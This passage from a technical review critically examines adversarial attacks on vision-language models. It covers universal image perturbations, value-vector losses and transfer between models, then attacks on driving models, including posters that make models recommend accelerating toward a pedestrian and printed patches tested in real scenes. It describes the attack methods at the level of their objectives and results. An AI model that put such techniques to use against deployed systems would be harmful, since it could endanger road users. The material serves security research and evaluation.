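These are untargeted success rates, so they count any answer that differs from the one for the clean image. The pseudo-code trains the perturbation towards a target text, but the rates don't measure how often the model gave that text. These results therefore don't contradict Luo and colleagues' near-zero rates, which counted only answers that matched the target exactly.

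The criterion is also generous for captions, because a caption's wording can change without the caption becoming wrong. The rates for classification and captions are all multiples of five per cent, which suggests a small number of test cases. Mittal and colleagues report each method's best result over several stages of training, which makes all the rates somewhat too high.

Mittal and colleagues infer from these results that there is a basic conflict between working across prompts and working across images. Kim and colleagues' pattern does both, which is evidence against such a conflict, at least for attackers who only want wrong answers. The difference may come from training. CroPA's loss is computed through the language model and rewards a particular text, whereas Kim and colleagues' loss is computed inside the encoder and rewards any change. They also trained on 200,000 photographs, while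 memory and computing time severely limited Mittal and colleagues.

### Moving value vectors towards a target

Mittal and colleagues borrowed the idea of value vectors for a different purpose. Instead of pushing an image's value vectors away from their clean state, they tried to pull them towards those of a reference image, which Stable Diffusion XL had generated from the target text. For the target "bomb", the street photograph's value vectors would come to resemble those of a picture of a bomb. They measured the remaining difference over the $N$ attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer):

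$$L_{\text{value}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1-\cos\big(V_i(x+\delta),\,V_i^{\text{target}}\big)\Big).$$

The attack should minimise this difference together with CroPA's loss. The paper's formula subtracts the difference instead, which would push the image away from the target. This is probably a slip, because the pseudo-code subtracts the similarity itself, so minimising the total pulls the image towards the target, as intended.

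On BLIP-2 with the target "bomb", the additional loss raised the targeted success rate from 91.0% to 97.2% on image-specific questions, from 81.8% to 94.2% on general questions and from 69.6% to 98.1% on captions. The average rose from 84.3% to 96.9%. The better starting point that Mittal and colleagues had tried averaged 92.6% with the same target.

They report a similar gain on OpenFlamingo, from 82.3% to 92.7%, but that baseline is doubtful. Three of the four success rates they give for ordinary CroPA on OpenFlamingo are identical to those they give elsewhere in the paper for Multi-P on BLIP-2 with the target "very good".

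The value-vector loss also helped perturbations transfer to other models. These rates are again untargeted.

| Computed on | Tested on | Image-specific questions: CroPA | With value-vector loss | Average over all prompts: CroPA | With value-vector loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | 41.7% | 57.8% | 50.7% | 68.5% |
| BLIP-2 | LLaVA | 25.7% | 34.2% | 30.4% | 53.3% |
| BLIP-2 | OpenFlamingo | 12.2% | 21.9% | 14.4% | 23.4% |
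| OpenFlamingo | BLIP-2 | 2.1% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 10.1% |

Transfer was best between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which have similar encoders, as one would expect if the loss exploits a weakness of the encoder. The last row is also a rough check on the effect of noise. A CroPA perturbation computed on OpenFlamingo changed only 2.1% of BLIP-2's answers to image-specific questions. If the same criterion applied throughout, noise of this size seldom changes an answer by itself.

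These results are consistent with Kim and colleagues' claim that value vectors strongly influence what the language model writes. They don't test whether one disturbance of the value vectors works for all images, because Mittal and colleagues used the value-vector loss on individually altered images and trained the shared perturbation without it. Mittal and colleagues did observe that the value vectors for a given target text were much the same across input images. This is unsurprising, since their loss pulls every image towards the same reference, whereas the vectors in Kim and colleagues' attack became alike without any reference.

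### Newer encoders and attacks

Kim and colleagues have since revised their paper under the title *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*. The revision adds Qwen-ViT, the image encoder of the newer Qwen vision-language models. Qwen-ViT's value vectors also lost their normal structure under a universal pattern, so the weakness extends beyond CLIP and closely related encoders.

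The revised paper also shows where the language models attended in the picture. Adding the pattern blurred or scattered the attention maps in all the models, especially in the deeper layers. If the image vectors have become alike, a question about the bicycle no longer has anything distinctive to match, so attention should spread out. The blurring may therefore be a result of the damaged features and not a separate cause of the wrong answers. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* also shows Grad-CAM heatmaps changing markedly under a universal perturbation, in models that match pictures with captions.

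*MADA-Attack*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes another universal perturbation. It reports average success rates of 82.6% on classification and 73.4% on captioning. For VQA and for matching images with text, it claims a 10% improvement over the best earlier method. This relative gain doesn't show how many questions the models still answered correctly.

### From universality to fusion

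One pattern can spoil the answers to every question even if the model uses the question perfectly, because the model would be applying the question to features that no longer describe the picture. Such a failure therefore doesn't show that the model makes little use of the question. In the limiting case, where every photograph produces the same vector $c$, the answer $g(c,q)$ can still vary with $q$. The model might answer "black" when asked about the bicycle's colour and "2" when asked how many cars there are.

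InstructBLIP behaved much like this. Kim and colleagues report that it still understood the prompts and answered in the right form but got the content wrong, so the question continued to affect its output. Text can also override the image. *GhostPrompt* (Zeng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) showed this in the reverse case, where one fixed piece of text steers a model's answers about many different images.

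What universality does reveal is a limit on what the later stages can do. Once the question is given, the answer $A$ depends on the picture $X$ only through the altered features. Information theory then gives

$$I(A;X\mid Q)\;\le\;I\big(v(X+\delta);X\mid Q\big),$$

where $Q$ is the question and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The answer can't contain more information about the picture than the features do. Reading the question helps the model select from those features, but it can't restore a difference between three cars and seven that the encoder has erased.

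Low scores alone don't prove that the encoder erased anything, however. The pattern is fixed, so anyone who knows it can subtract it and recover the photograph almost exactly. The altered features may also still contain much of the scene, in a form that the rest of the model wasn't trained to use. One could test this by freezing the encoder and training a new Q-Former, or a simple classifier, on the features of altered photographs. If it could learn to count the cars, the features must still contain that information. The published results show only that the existing models failed to compensate for the changed features, and a retrained one might do better.

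The results also can't show which layer of a model combines the image with the question. Layers 14 to 17 of CLIP were a good target for the attack, but they come before fusion, so a perturbation that targets them damages the input to every possible fusion stage. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) deliberately uses this generality by training its perturbations on separate image and text encoders, because some models have no encoder that combines the two.

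LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.3 on VQA v2 and InstructBLIP scored 46.8. Bringing the question into the Q-Former might give InstructBLIP some protection, but the gap may also reflect the models' different encoders or the different pattern Kim and colleagues trained for each model. The Q-Former could also help just by condensing the image, if Wang and colleagues are right that LLaVA's simpler connection passes on more of the corruption.

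Testing untuned BLIP-2 could help distinguish these explanations, since its Q-Former condenses the image without receiving the question. An experimenter could add the pattern made for InstructBLIP's encoder to BLIP-2's images and compare what share of its score each model loses. If BLIP-2 also kept answering in sensible language and lost about the same share, condensing the image would explain the protection. If it lost a much larger share, receiving the question early would be the better explanation, although the models' different training would leave some doubt.

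## Driving models that answer many questions about one road scene

A vision-language driving model takes frames from a car's camera and answers questions about them in words. Users ask several questions about the same frames: what is on the road (perception), what it will do next (prediction) and how the car should respond (planning). If the street photograph came from such a camera, the questions might be "What is ahead?", "Will the dog cross?" and "Should the car brake?" Someone who tampers with the scene doesn't choose these questions or their wording. Some models also turn their output into steering and braking, so a wrong answer can change how the car drives.

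### Many wordings, many frames

In *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented ADvLM, which they describe as the first visual attack designed for these models. They wanted one perturbation to keep working when people phrase the same instruction differently and when the view shifts as the car moves.

For the wording, GPT-4V writes variants of an instruction, such as "turn left ahead" for "turn left at the intersection". ADvLM keeps the variants $t_i$ with the lowest value of

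$$\mathcal B(t,t_i)=SE(t_i)+\beta\,\mathcal D(t,t_i),$$

where $SE$ measures how uncertain the meaning is and $\mathcal D$ is the distance between the word vectors of the variant and the original $t$. The stated aim is varied wording with a constant meaning. But with a positive $\beta$, the formula favours variants close to the original, so either it contains a slip or the library is less varied than intended.

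To handle the changing view, ADvLM adds the same noise to every frame of a sequence but computes it on only a few. It selects the first frame, then repeatedly selects the frame whose attention map least resembles the average map of the frames already chosen. It also varies the perspective while computing the noise. It optimizes the noise to make an undesirable response likely across the chosen frames and the variants of one instruction. This resembles the multi-prompt baseline that CroPA improved on, except that all the prompts mean the same thing.

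The main tests used DriveLM, which answers questions about single images, and Dolphins, which takes video. Zhang and colleagues extended each model's benchmark with reworded questions. They used six chosen frames for Dolphins and one for DriveLM. The noise limit was 0.1 of the pixel range, or about 25 levels out of 255, which is three times QAVA's limit. The scores below combine measures of correctness and language with a grade from a language model.

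| Attack | DriveLM, white-box | Dolphins, white-box | DriveLM, noise computed on Dolphins | Dolphins, noise computed on DriveLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.55 | 42.63 | 56.55 | 42.63 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.01 | 43.61 | 51.74 | 41.16 |
| Projected gradient descent | 42.49 | 33.60 | 52.10 | 40.53 |
| ADvLM | 39.58 | 32.99 | 49.06 | 39.54 |

In the white-box tests, ordinary projected gradient descent achieved most of the score reduction that ADvLM did, and the two were nearly equal on Dolphins. In the black-box tests, where the attacker had no access to the target model's internals, ADvLM lowered the scores by 7.5 and 3.1 points. The simpler single-step method lowered DriveLM's score by 4.8 points in the same setting, so ADvLM's additional techniques account for only part of the total drop.

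Noise computed on DriveLM also lowered the scores of general-purpose models answering driving questions, from 48.77 to 30.83 for LLaVA and from 49.89 to 35.13 for GPT-4V. Two earlier attacks designed to transfer between models lowered these scores by about as much.

The DriveLM test may have been small. Accuracy on it was 71.43% without an attack, 61.90% under projected gradient descent and 52.38% under ADvLM, which match 30, 26 and 22 correct answers out of 42. If there were 42 questions with a definite answer, ADvLM caused four more wrong answers than projected gradient descent.

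### The same question in other words

Zhang and colleagues then tested the noise on sets of three and five equivalent wordings of each DriveLM question and averaged the scores. The drops from the score without noise are in brackets.

| Wordings per question | No attack | Projected gradient descent | ADvLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.55 | 42.49 (14.06) | 39.58 (16.97) |
| 3 | 56.79 | 49.14 (7.65) | 44.78 (12.01) |
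| 5 | 57.16 | 55.49 (1.67) | 50.54 (6.62) |

Zhang and colleagues report ADvLM's drop for three wordings as 11.01, but the paper's scores give 12.01. Either way, ADvLM held up much better than the standard attack, which had almost no effect on average over five wordings. But ADvLM still lost about 60% of its effect, so the paper overstates the result when it concludes that ADvLM stays highly effective as the wording varies.

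It may also have worked mainly on the wordings used to compute it. Zhang and colleagues considered three variants sufficient for the attack, and they don't report keeping the test wordings out of the library. If the set of five wordings contains the set of three, scores on the two added wordings averaged about 59 under ADvLM, slightly above their clean average of about 58. But the same calculation gives an implausible 65 for projected gradient descent, so the larger set may not contain the smaller one.

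ADvLM's loss uses only variants of one instruction. Two wordings of a question, such as "How many cars are there?" and "Count the cars", have the same answer and depend on the same part of the picture, whereas a question about the dog shares neither. The paper reports separate scores for questions about weather, traffic and other subjects, but no test of noise computed for one question on a different question. The results therefore show partial robustness to rewording, but not whether the noise is question-agnostic in the sense that QAVA's is.

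### A simulated road and a real vehicle

When a model drives, each decision changes what the camera records next, an effect that question sets can't test. Zhang and colleagues used their attack, ADvLM, on LMDrive, a model that controls a car in the CARLA driving simulator, and averaged five runs per setting. ADvLM lowered the infraction score, which falls as a car commits more offences, from 0.787 to 0.599, and projected gradient descent lowered it to 0.608. The attacks differed more on collisions with other vehicles, where ADvLM raised the measure from 0.832 to 2.954 and projected gradient descent raised it to 1.454.

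They also ran Dolphins on a small autonomous vehicle with the instruction "go straight". The vehicle left its route in 7 of 10 runs with the attack and in none of 10 without. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but with ten runs the true rate under attack could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. They did not run the vehicle with random noise of the same strength, so the trial can't separate the effect of ADvLM's pattern from that of a badly degraded image.

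The researchers used a physical vehicle but added the noise digitally, to the camera's data before the model received it. They used one instruction throughout, so the trial did not test the noise with a reworded instruction or a different question.

### What changes when the perturbation is an object

Digital noise covers the whole frame, including the sky, and stays at fixed pixel positions, while a printed pattern occupies one surface that the camera records from a changing angle and distance. Sunlight, shadow and exposure alter the print's colours, and a printer can't reproduce every colour in the computed pattern. Any of these effects may erase differences of a few levels per pixel.

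Distance alone removes a lot of detail. In a simulation from *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), a poster on a bus shelter filled 5–7% of the camera's width from about 10 metres. Dolphins works on images 336 pixels wide, so if it shrinks the whole frame to that size, the poster is only 17 to 24 pixels across. From 30 metres it would be 6 to 8 pixels across, narrower than one of the encoder's patches. The attack did fail at 30 metres and beyond.

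A few studies have placed objects in the scene, mostly in simulation. Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, give the most direct evidence that one object can mislead a model on several kinds of question. Without using any question in the objective, they computed a paint pattern for a car in CARLA that pushes the features of the image encoder and the connecting module away from their clean values. Against Dolphins, the pattern succeeded on 78% of planning tests, 56% of prediction tests and 28% of perception tests, while a random pattern never succeeded.

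These are separate averages, so they don't show how often all three answers about one scene were wrong. If the tests used the same scenes, all three were wrong in at most 28% of them. Yet Kong and colleagues define a successful attack as one that changes the answer to every possible text. The low figure for perception is perhaps unsurprising, since a car can still be recognised when its paint is strange.

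The camera positions also limit the result. Kong and colleagues placed the camera 5 or 10 metres from the car, at pitch angles of 22.5, 45 and 67.5 degrees. Success was lowest at the smallest angle, and a car's own camera usually points along the road at an even smaller one. They report 78% success at 5 metres and 56% at 10. These are the same figures as for planning and prediction, which may be a coincidence or a mix-up. They say the attack works mainly when the attacker has full access to the model.

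Their random pattern cut the average word-level similarity between Dolphins' answers and its answers without the pattern from 1 to about 0.60, but never succeeded on any of the three tasks. A model can evidently phrase an answer quite differently and still be right. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, use word overlap to judge whether digital changes to driving videos alter a model's description. On one dataset, they report success rates of 84.2% against the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL and 46.2% against Dolphins, but some of those successes may be harmless rewording.

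### Seeing the pedestrian and accelerating anyway

Fernandez and colleagues tested simulated posters and billboards against the driving models Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. They designed a poster at a crossing to make the models recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian, and a billboard on a motorway to make them recommend turning right into a concrete barrier. Across both scenes, the models gave the unsafe recommendation in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without an attack.

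The attack also changed the models' descriptions of the scene. The share of frames in which Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian fell from 92.3% to 21.2%, and LeapVAD's share fell from 94.6% to 48.2%. This is limited evidence that the attack works whatever the question, because it targeted the description as well as the action. Its target sentence for the crossing combined the instruction to accelerate with the claim that the road was clear. Fernandez and colleagues also searched the models' text for words such as "pedestrian" rather than asking each model a separate question about people.

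The two measures don't always agree, though. LeapVAD recommended accelerating in 68.4% of frames at the crossing and mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2%. If both figures cover the same frames, it did both in at least 16.6% of them. The same calculation for the barrier gives at least 27% for every model. A correct answer about what is on the road therefore doesn't guarantee a safe answer about what to do. This fits Kong and colleagues' tests, where attacks were more successful on planning than on perception.

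In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), posters computed for one of the three models also kept 73% to 91% of their success on another, although the models combine image and text in different ways. But the patch comparison reports no test with an ordinary advertisement or a random pattern of the same size, so it's hard to tell how much of the damage any conspicuous roadside object would cause.

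### Tests with real objects

Few physical tests exist. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested patches on a real vehicle. Their method, CAD, starts from a driving error, works out a false description of the scene that would explain it, and moves the image's features towards that description. It also tries to reverse a judgement of whether the scene is safe. Neither step depends on the user's wording. On a road-following task, route completion fell by 61.11%, and the vehicle hit another vehicle that served as an obstacle. A single driving task can't show whether the patches would also have changed answers about other things in view.

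In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) directly compare digital and printed versions of an attack. They computed small patches whose features suggest a stop sign, again without using a question. They first added the patches digitally to 992 road images and tested general-purpose models on them. GPT-4o identified the false sign as the main influence on the car's next decision in 40.3% of cases, and in 37.4% its answer was to stop because of the sign. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 15.4% and 15.0%.

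One false object can thus affect both perception and planning, but these two questions are closely linked because a model that identifies a stop sign in the scene should also recommend stopping. The result is weak evidence that the false sign would change answers to unrelated questions, such as how many cars are parked on the right.

Guo and colleagues then printed patches for ten real scenes and photographed them in place.

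| Model | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Across the four models, successes fell from 15 in 40 to 8 in 40, even though the researchers had designed the patches to work despite changes in light, angle and distance. The size of the drop is uncertain because all the results come from the same ten scenes. The researchers did not test the patches on a vehicle. They also left out Dolphins and DriveLM, which they considered too closely fitted to those models' own datasets.

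Written words are another kind of physical change. *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography* (2024) describes misleading text in road scenes that can target several reasoning tasks at once, and cautions that unpredictable traffic may make it much less consistent. Such text can address each task explicitly, so its success wouldn't show that damage to one answer spreads to the others. A more informative test would be to keep one printed object in place, photograph it from a moving car, and ask about things the attacker had not considered. Guo and colleagues' printed-patch results don't separate perception from planning, so they can't show whether a single photograph misled the model on even those two questions.
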